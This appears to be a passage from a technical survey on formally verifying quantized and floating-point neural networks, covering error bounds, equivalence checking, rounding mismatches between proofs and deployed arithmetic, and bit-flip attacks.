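In the opening example, rounding to F fractional bits moves each weight by at most half a step, or 2^−(F+1). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, each score also moves by at most this amount, so 2e is 2^−F. This is below the lead of 0.05 when F is 5 or more, which guarantees answer A. At 2 bits, the condition fails because 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2, but the answer is still A, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

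A larger region makes the condition harder to meet. If each input can vary by 0.05, the lead can fall to 0.40 · 0.95 − 0.35 · 1.05 = 0.0125, and the condition requires 7 bits, even though the 5-bit classifier still outputs A throughout that region.

The condition also works in reverse, so a large enough lead in the quantized network proves that the original is robust. It also explains the failed attacks, because a solver may stop at an input where the wrong label barely wins, and a counterexample is sure to carry over only if that label wins by more than 2e.

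This approach is useful in practice because a verifier for real-valued networks can compute m and a separate analysis can bound e, so a bit-precise solver doesn't have to handle the whole robustness problem. The strength of the result depends on how tight the bound on e is.

### Following the error through both networks

The simplest way to bound the error is to compute the output range of each network and subtract one range from the other. This gives a very loose bound. If both outputs lie between 2 and 4, subtraction allows an error of up to 2 in either direction, even if the two networks are identical.

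*QEBVerif* instead carries the difference between the networks forward one layer at a time. Let x be a real-valued neuron's inputs and w its weights, and let x̃ and w̃ be the quantized versions converted back to real numbers. Before the activation, and leaving out the final rounding, the two sums differ by

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x

The first term is the error carried over from the previous layer, and the second is the error from rounding the weights. The method then adds the bias error and half a rounding step in each direction.

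The paper's example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with no biases. The weights into the hidden neurons are (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.7, 0.8), and those into the output are (0.3, 0.7). Rounded to the nearest quarter, they become (1.25, −0.25), (−0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.75). The first quantized input ranges from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. These numbers represent fifteenths in the original network and sixteenths in the quantized one, so the two networks' inputs already differ slightly.

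For the first hidden neuron, the bounds add up as follows:

| Source of error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the inputs | −0.059 | −0.022 |
| Rounded weights | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Rounded result | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

The activation functions need more care because the original network applies a ReLU and the quantized one a clamp with two limits. Over a given region, a ReLU may be always active, always inactive or either, and the clamp has six such patterns, which gives 18 combinations. The difference between the two neurons' values stays the same if both are certain to pass their values through unchanged, and becomes zero if both are certain to output zero.

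Carrying the differences to the output gives a much narrower range than subtraction. The region contains only 49 inputs, so one can also run both networks on all of them and see how much slack remains:

| Method | Quantized output minus original output |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | −0.354 to 0.330 |
| Following the difference layer by layer | −0.245 to 0.118 |
| Running all 49 inputs | −0.152 to 0.002 |

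Earlier methods for comparing two networks could account for rounded weights but not rounded activations, so they left out part of the error. In a smaller region of the same example, rounding the weights alone causes an error of at most 0.044, and rounding the activations as well raises that bound to 0.067.

### Symbolic bounds

Intervals do not record which errors have a common cause. A second version of the method in *QEBVerif* therefore bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs and substitutes numbers only at the end, so that terms common to both networks can cancel. It takes two to three times as long but usually gives much tighter bounds.

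On an 8-bit MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the average width of the error range was 55 with subtraction, 41 with intervals and 3.5 with symbolic bounds. Subtraction and intervals proved none of the 150 error limits tested, five for each of 30 images, while symbolic bounds proved 86. On a larger network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, symbolic bounds proved 27 of 150 and took over four minutes each time.

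Very coarse rounding can make the symbolic version worse than subtraction. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network with the smallest input changes, the symbolic version's error range was 146 wide, compared with 0.7 for subtraction. The symbolic bounds include half a large rounding step for every neuron, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. Subtraction uses plain ranges for the quantized network, which the clamp keeps small.

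### Exact error bounds with integer programming

If propagation cannot prove the requested limit ε on the output difference, *QEBVerif* encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program with the same input. The absolute value of the difference d is written as 2·max(d, 0) − d, and the maximum takes one binary variable, as a ReLU does. The solver then searches for an input on which the outputs differ by at least ε. If no such input exists, the limit holds. This makes the method complete, apart from the solver's numerical tolerances.

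The combined test had 2,700 tasks, with an hour and up to 24 threads for each. Symbolic propagation alone settled 60.19 per cent of them, and adding the integer program raised this to 85.67 per cent. Giving the solver the error ranges of the hidden neurons as extra constraints settled another 79 tasks, for a total of 88.59 per cent, although it slowed the solver on some tasks.

These percentages measure how often the tool could decide whether a stated limit on the change in score held, not how often the label survived. The limits on MNIST were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If every score can move by up to 8, the margin condition requires a lead of more than 16. The tool bounds only the predicted label's score, because the paper defines the problem that way for classifiers. Proving that the label survives also requires bounds on the other labels' scores.

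The paper also compares error with robustness, using 30 MNIST images and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. As the permitted input change grew from 3 to 7, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its error ranges hardly changed, while the 4-bit version became less robust and its error grew. The paper suggests that with fewer bits, a small change to the input can cause a large jump in a hidden neuron's value. In QVIP's tests, networks with more bits were also more robust. However, two bit widths of one network cannot establish a rule, and the two-input classifier is a counterexample to any strict one.

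### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues bound the error with zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, unknown numbers between −1 and 1. If one value is 3 + ε₁ and another is 2 + ε₁, where ε₁ is a noise symbol, their difference is exactly 1, whereas subtracting their intervals gives the range −1 to 3. A weighted sum of values in this form has the same form, so zonotopes represent it exactly.

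Rounding and clamping do not keep it. The method encloses both in a single sloping strip and adds one noise symbol for the strip's height. Take the running neuron 2a − b, with a and b each within 2 of a = 3, b = 5. Before rounding, its value v lies between −1.25 and 1.75, and the output is 0, 1 or 2. The strip is

0.727v − 0.364 ≤ y ≤ 0.727v + 0.909

Debbas and colleagues enclose the rounding and the clamp together in a strip 1.27 high, and they prove that no single strip of this kind can be narrower. Enclosing the rounding first and then the clamp would give a strip 1.55 high and use two noise symbols.

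A tighter version, constrained zonotopes, also adds the constraint that y lies between 0 and 2. It collects such inequalities from every layer and solves linear programs at the end. Adding more inequalities tightened the result by less than 0.6 per cent, and leaving them out reduced the time by 35 to 46 per cent.

The comparison with *QEBVerif*'s symbolic analysis used ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the error range across all outputs. The radius is the largest permitted input change, in steps of 1/256.

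| Radius | Symbolic analysis | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 13 | 74.0 | 175.0 | 111.9 |
| 19 | 194.4 | 512.2 | 326.5 |
| 26 | 435.0 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave ranges about 70 to 85 per cent narrower than the symbolic analysis and took 65 to 80 per cent less time. From radius 13 onwards, the symbolic analysis gave narrower ranges. Plain zonotopes took a few thousandths of a second at every radius and were on average about 300 times faster than the symbolic analysis.

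Most of the gain comes from the coarsest networks. At radius 6 and 6 bits, the width was 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for symbolic analysis. The corresponding widths were 5.1 and 7.6 at 8 bits, and 3.7 and 2.8 at 10 bits. The advantage is therefore small at 8 bits, the usual precision in practice, and disappears at 10. All the regions surround a single input point, so the results could differ around other points.

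At larger radii, the zonotope bounds hardly reflect quantization error. At radius 19 they change by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits, although finer rounding should reduce the error. The method analyses the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end. Debbas and colleagues tried using the same input noise symbols for both networks, but the average width only changed from 361.1 to 361.2. The slack therefore probably comes from the activations, where each network adds its own noise symbols, which cannot cancel.

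By the margin condition, if two scores have the same error range, quantization can shrink the lead of one over the other by the full width of that range. Even with the smallest average width in the table, the label is guaranteed to survive only if the lead is above 1.4. At radius 13, the better method would require a lead of 74. The integer program in *QEBVerif* could tighten such bounds, but it takes far longer than either analysis and is not included in the comparison.

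### Comparing labels instead of scores

An error bound δ limits how far the original and quantized networks' scores can differ. If it holds for every permitted input, the networks are often called δ-equivalent. Li, Song and Li (2026) call this ε-similarity in *SimCert*. For a classifier, one can instead require the two networks to agree on the label of every permitted input. Neither condition implies the other, because a tiny change in the scores can change the label when the top scores are close, and doubling every score can exceed δ without changing any label.

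Label equivalence rarely holds over a region that contains a decision boundary. In the opening example, the original classifier switches labels at x₂ = 1.143x₁ and the 5-bit version at x₂ = 1.182x₁. They give different labels to every positive input between those lines, such as (1, 1.16). The difference matters little if the original has low confidence there, but a strict equivalence check still fails. A useful check therefore has to limit the inputs, for instance to those close to known examples.

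Comparing the two networks is also useful for security, because an attacker can build a network that behaves well at full precision and differently once quantized.

### Choosing the number of bits

*CEG4N* (2022) uses label equivalence to decide how many bits each layer needs. It alternates between two steps:

1. An optimiser finds the smallest total number of bits for which the quantized network gives the same labels as the original on a stored list of inputs.
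2. A verifier checks whether the two networks are equivalent. If they are not, it returns an input on which they disagree, which joins the list.

The search ends when the verifier finds no disagreement or every layer has reached the maximum width.

The opening classifier illustrates this search when x₁ is fixed at 1 and x₂ is 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. The list starts with x₂ = 1.0, where the original outputs A, and 2 bits is the smallest width that gives the same output. The verifier then finds a disagreement at x₂ = 1.2, where the original outputs B and the 2-bit version outputs A. With both inputs on the list, the 3-bit and 4-bit versions fail at x₂ = 1.0, but the 5-bit version matches the original on both. The verifier finds no disagreement among the five inputs, so the search stops at 5 bits.

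This finds bit widths that a cautious error bound would reject, because it tests the network's actual behavior instead of assuming worst-case rounding. However, each candidate width needs its own proof. A binary search could also miss the smallest width that works, because robustness can be gained and lost as bits are added.

The margin condition is more predictable. In the two-input example, the worst-case error halves with each extra bit, so once the condition holds, it holds at every higher precision. *QEBVerif* proposes using computed error bounds in this way to guide the balance between a network's size and its robustness. For deeper networks, however, the computed bound can widen as bits are added. On the ACAS Xu network at the smallest radius, the range from subtraction widened from 0.7 at 4 bits to 3.6 at 8 bits.

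### Guarantees for most inputs

All of these guarantees fail if a single input breaks them. Li and colleagues consider this too strict for many uses, because a developer might have to discard a good compressed network over an input that almost never occurs. A failed check also does not show how common the problem is. Two networks can both fail even if one deviates too far on 0.5 per cent of inputs and the other on 10 per cent.

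Their method certifies that the two scores differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region, measured by volume or by a chosen probability distribution. They call γ a confidence level, but it does not describe how sure the verifier is of its answer. The certified radius is the size of the largest region around a given input for which the guarantee holds.

The calculation starts from linear bounds on the difference between the networks, as in the symbolic analysis above. It then treats the input as random and bounds the probability that the difference leaves the permitted range. Earlier work on probabilistic robustness used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on a random quantity's range. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on its variance. This helps because compression usually changes the output by similar amounts across a region,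 so the variance is low.

Their example has one input, x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the permitted range is −0.5 to 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within this range for at least 13.9 per cent of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees it for at least 23.6 per cent. The paper reports this as an 11.3 per cent improvement, meaning the relative reduction in the share of inputs without a guarantee.

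Both figures are far below what the same bounds allow. The upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.556, which covers 77.8 per cent of the inputs. Computing the probability directly takes a line of algebra with one input variable but is much harder with hundreds, where a general inequality becomes useful even if it is loose.

The method can also compare a network with a pruned version, which has some neurons removed. It replaces the missing neurons with ones that output zero so that the layers line up. For quantized networks, it calculates the error mainly from the differences in weights and biases between two ReLU networks. A certificate covers rounded activations only if the calculation also includes that rounding.

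This kind of guarantee is more useful against random disturbances than against deliberate attacks. If 99.9 per cent of the inputs near an image are safe, random sensor noise will seldom produce an unsafe one, provided the noise follows the assumed distribution. An attacker, however, can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Each pixel of an MNIST image has at least two possible values within one grey level of its current value, so at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images lie that close to any digit, and 0.1 per cent of that is a number with more than 230 digits.

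## Whether the verified arithmetic is the arithmetic that runs (2021–2026)

A proof about a network's formula applies to the deployed program only if the program returns the label that the formula predicts for every input in the region. Some hardware adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so a single input can have several possible outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore requires the property to hold for all of them. Most of the evidence that differences between the program and the formula matter comes from floating-point networks, where the verifier models real-number arithmetic but the machine rounds after every operation.

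### Real-number proofs and floating-point programs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which a robustness proof fails in the running network. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR10, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify, an exact verifier built on Gurobi, certified 94.63 per cent of MNIST images as robust to changes of up to 0.1, and 44.73 per cent of CIFAR10 images as robust to changes of up to 2/255.

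They took 32 certified images from each dataset and darkened them until MIPVerify reported that the network was only just robust. They then looked for a misclassified image within the permitted distance. They tested five of the ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, which are mathematically equal but round differently.

| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
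| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The entries count the images for which the search found a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts. The Winograd method, which is faster but accumulates more rounding error, accounts for 32 of these successes.

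These figures don't show how often an ordinary certificate fails, because the darkened images were chosen to lie close to the limit of the network's robustness. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds gave it an accidental safety margin. That margin disappears if an attacker also designs the network, and Jia and Rinard built such a network, for which CROWN gave a false proof.

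The margin condition from the previous section would solve the problem if someone proved a bound e on the floating-point error. Jia and Rinard argue that requiring a slightly larger lead or radius is not enough, because a network can magnify rounding errors.

### The order of additions

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, every whole number up to 2²⁴ is exact, but 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 2, while starting with 2²⁴, adding the ones separately and then adding −2²⁴ gives 0, because both ones are lost to rounding.

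A verifier that accounts for rounding in its intervals and adds from left to right gets the interval from 2 to 2, because no rounding occurs in that order. This interval contains the true sum but not the 0 that another machine computes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that interval analysis encloses the machine's result if it follows the machine's order of additions, but can miss that result if it uses a different order. The same applies to the more refined linear bounds and zonotopes.

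To test existing tools, they took an MNIST network with the same two convolutional layers as Jia and Rinard's and added hidden triggers that depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Each altered network classifies 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when its trigger is inactive, but only 0.11 per cent when it is active. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and batches of 1 or 10 images. They then checked 100 images per network with ten configurations of eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly.

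| What the trigger reacts to | Environments that set it off | Verifier configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

On one graphics card with PyTorch, switching from single images to batches of ten turned off the easiest trigger. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because none of the eight environments added the numbers in an order that activates the trigger. The three researchers still count it as a failure because some machine might use such an order. All these networks are sabotaged, so the experiment matters most to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

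### Why integer sums are safer

Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as no value saturates. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantization as a remedy, and *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get sound proofs.

Quantization can help even on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes any machine error smaller than half of s₀s₁. The neuron in the running example has weights that are multiples of 1/4 and whole-number inputs, so rounding removes any error below 1/8. A binarized layer usually has no error to remove, because its sums stay far below 2²⁴ and 32-bit floating point represents them exactly. An 8-bit layer can exceed that limit. The product of an unsigned activation and a signed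 weight can reach 32,640 in magnitude, so exactness is certain only up to 514 inputs.

### From the sum to the next layer

The rest of an integer layer offers more room for disagreement. A common library routine works as follows:

1. It multiplies 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a 32-bit register, the accumulator.
2. It adds the bias and corrects for the zero points.
3. It rescales the total by multiplying it by a stored integer and shifting the result to the right.
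4. It rounds, adds the output's zero point, and clamps the result to 8 bits.

The published encodings model these steps to different degrees:

| Part of the computation | Treatment in published encodings |
|---|---|
| 32-bit accumulator | Exact sums, which match as long as the total fits |
| Integer multiplier and shift | Mostly a shift alone; EQV, the tool of Huang and colleagues, multiplies by a real number |
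| Rounding rule | One fixed rule per tool: down for Giacobbe and colleagues and for Mistry and colleagues, nearest with halves up for QVIP and EQV |
| Zero points | Included in EQV; the others use fixed-point formats, where the zero point is 0 |
| Fused operations | EQV merges the ReLU into the clamp; other fusions have to happen before encoding |
| Floating-point layers | Outside the integer encodings |

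Exact sums are a safe model of the accumulator for the networks in this literature, because the sum of about 65,000 products of the largest size fits into 32 bits. On a chip with a 16-bit accumulator, the sum of just two such products can overflow. Alsmann and colleagues describe a finite arithmetic by its width, rounding rule and overflow rule, and apply both rules after every operation. Their arithmetic and the fixed-point theory of Baranowski and colleagues both differ from a library that rounds only once per layer.

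Changing only the rounding rule can invalidate a proof. Rounding down instead of to the nearest integer changes the example neuron's output on 92 of its 256 inputs. The toy classifier answers "yes" for outputs of 2 or more, so it answers "yes" to a = 7, b = 4 under both rules. If each input can change by 1, the smallest sum is 7, at a = 6, b = 5, which gives 1.75 after division by 4. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 2, so the classifier is robust around this input. Rounding down gives 1, which changes the answer to "no" and makes a = 6, b = 5 a counterexample.

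Rescaling causes subtler differences. For example, if the sum is 15 and the scale is 0.3, the exact product is 4.5. One library might store the scale as a 32-bit floating-point number and round halves to the nearest even integer. Its floating-point product rounds to exactly 4.5, so the output is 4. Another might represent 0.3 as 1,288,490,189 divided by 2³². This fraction is slightly too large, so the product is just above 4.5 and the output is 5. EQV's rounding inequalities also give 5. To match the first library, an encoding would have to include both the floating-point product and the rule for halves.

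Zero points are simple to model, but they are easy to get wrong at the edge of an image, where a convolution pads the input with real zeros. In the opening section's format, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50, the correct padding value is the integer 50, because the integer 0 represents −1.

Fusion merges consecutive operations, which changes where rounding happens. Dividing 5 by 4 in one step gives 1.25, which rounds to 1. Halving 5 twice and rounding each time gives 3 and then 2. Libraries also fold batch normalization into the weights. If the quantization step is 0.25, the weight is 0.3 and the normalization factor is 1.5, folding before quantization gives 0.45, which rounds to 0.5. Quantizing the weight first rounds it to 0.25, and multiplying then gives 0.375. An encoder should therefore read the integers from the exported network, after all fusions.

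Some schemes return to floating point between layers. Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested their graph networks with PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which stores weights as 8-bit integers but keeps activations in floating point until just before each multiplication. Their complexity theorem assumes a single finite arithmetic throughout, so it applies to a slightly different kind of network. If a library dynamically chooses one scale for a whole batch, an image's label can also depend on the other images in the batch, so local robustness can no longer be defined for a single input alone.

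Running the device's program and the encoded function on the same inputs takes little compute and can find many of these mismatches. For the neuron in the running example, rounding halves up and rounding halves to even give different results on 26 of 256 inputs, so 50 random tests would miss the difference only about once in 200 attempts. Such tests cannot rule out a mismatch that occurs on one input in a billion.

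### Checking the program itself

Another approach, available as the tool *QNNVerifier*, checks a network's C code with the model checker ESBMC. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) tested it on single-threaded code in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*. An "assume" statement restricts the inputs, and an "assert" statement expresses the property to check. ESBMC searches for an execution that satisfies every assumption and violates the assertion.

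In one example from the paper, whether a property holds depends on how the code rounds the inputs. A small network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic the output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, the paper reports an output of about 2.687, which violates the property. That result comes from truncating the inputs. Rounding them to the nearest value instead gives 2.75, so the property holds.

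Sena and colleagues tested two tiny classifiers and a set of larger networks:

| | Iris flowers | Vowel images | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4, 7 and 3 neurons | 25, 10, 4 and 5 neurons | six hidden layers, ReLU |
| Activation | hyperbolic tangent | sigmoid | ReLU |
| Formats | 8, 16 and 32 bits | 8, 16 and 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Questions | 81 | 75 | 45 |
| Proved | 72 | 22 | 45 |
| Counterexamples | 9 | 53 | 0 |

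Most runs finished within minutes, although running times varied by six orders of magnitude. The standard ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons in total, but both papers describe them as having 300 in each hidden layer.

The first two columns depend on the look-up tables for curved activation functions, here with a resolution of 0.01. At a resolution of 0.1, one proof became a counterexample. At 0.001, the verifier ran out of memory on 66 of the 156 questions, including all 62 that had counterexamples. Sena and colleagues confirmed the counterexamples in a version of the networks without tables, but no such test can confirm a proof. The approximation is harmless if the device uses the same table.

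The ACAS Xu proofs cover coarsely rounded networks, which may behave quite differently from the originals. To prevent overflow, Sena and colleagues reserved 28 of the 32 bits for the sign and whole-number part. The remaining four bits represent fractions only in steps of one sixteenth, so a weight of 0.03 becomes zero. The result is therefore weaker than it seems when compared with that of the real-valued verifier Marabou, which timed out on 13 of the same 45 networks.

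Something similar happened with the Iris network at 6 bits, where every property held. The sign and the whole-number part took up all six bits, so inputs that should range from 0 to 1 could only be 0 or 1. With more bits, the verdicts were erratic before they settled. One property held at 8 bits, failed from 9 to 11, and held again from 12 upwards.

This approach accounts for differences between a mathematical model and a C program, but its results apply to a device only if the device runs that program. Both tools generate the C code from a trained model, while a phone or graphics card would normally run a library's parallel code. The fixed-point functions in the generated code also round every product to the chosen format, unlike a library with a 32-bit accumulator. Sena and colleagues leave parallel implementations for future work.

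### Weights that change in memory

Even if the formula matches the program exactly, a proof holds only while the weights in memory stay the same. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and attackers can exploit this effect, known as Rowhammer. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes 85 to −43. Floating-point weights are more vulnerable because a flipped exponent bit can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. Quantization limits the damage, but *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* cites an attack that needed, on average, a single well-chosen bit flip.

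The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, checks whether a network stays robust over an input region when an attacker may flip up to n bits in each of m parameters. In one example, a 4-bit weight of −1 is stored as 1111, and flipping a single bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. For one input, changing the weight to 7 raises the second label's score from −0.14 to 1 while the first label's score stays at 0, so the network's answer changes.

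Checking every altered network separately is slow, because a network with 50,000 8-bit parameters has 400,000 possible single-bit flips. BFAVerifier instead gives the attacked parameter a range of values and carries linear bounds through the network, using an extension of DeepPoly. A range such as −5 to 7 contains many values that no flip can produce, so the tool divides such ranges into smaller ones. If the bounds remain inconclusive, it encodes the question as a mixed-integer program for Gurobi.

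The experiments covered MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4- to 8-bit weights, and attacks that flip 1 to 4 bits. The range method was up to 30 times faster than checking the altered networks one by one with DeepPoly. For most of the unaltered networks, BFAVerifier proved that no attack could succeed.

These guarantees have a different gap, because only the parameters are integers and the paper assumes that the device converts them back and computes in floating point. DeepPoly was among the verifiers that failed to detect the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, and an extension of it based on real arithmetic has the same weakness. The threat model also excludes attackers who can write to memory directly.

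In a binarized network, flipping a weight changes a neuron's count by one. A neuron with a threshold of 50 and a current count of 60 can therefore tolerate any ten flipped weights. Its stored threshold is more fragile, because one flipped bit can turn 50 into 114, and a neuron with 100 inputs would then never output +1.

### What a proof about a binarized network leaves out

The Boolean formula for a BNN usually takes as input an image already converted to bits or small integers. Software may first crop, resize and rescale the image, often in floating point. A fixed threshold on raw 8-bit pixels is safe from rounding error because neighbouring grey levels differ by 1/255, which is far larger than any such error. But resizing averages several pixels, and an average can fall so close to the threshold that two image libraries produce different bits. Preprocessing can also enlarge a small change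 to the original photograph, so the network's robustness does not by itself guarantee the same robustness to changes in that photograph.

If a network keeps its first or last layer in real arithmetic, the floating-point problems return at that layer.

Batch normalization can introduce rounding errors even in a fully binarized layer. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0.9, a shift of −0.1, no bias, and a scale and standard deviation of 1. An encoder that computes the threshold in 64-bit floating point gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the formula gives +1 for a weighted sum of 1. A program that runs the normalization as written computes 1 − 0.9 − 0.1, gets about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and returns −1. For a neuron with three inputs, a sum of 1 occurs on three of the eight input patterns. The mismatch disappears if the device stores the whole-number threshold from the formula and compares counts, which also takes less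 computation.

The compiler and the chip can also make the arithmetic that runs differ from the arithmetic that was verified. A correct compiler cannot change the result of an integer sum by reordering it, but some settings allow it to reorder floating-point sums, which can change the result. A compiler bug or faulty memory can cause errors in either kind of program. The checkable certificates of Yang and colleagues do not cover the compiler or the chip, because they start from the formula. The circuit-based method of Cheng and colleagues could come closer to the hardware if engineers verified the circuit description they used to build the chip, but the proof would still not cover manufacturing defects or later bit flips.
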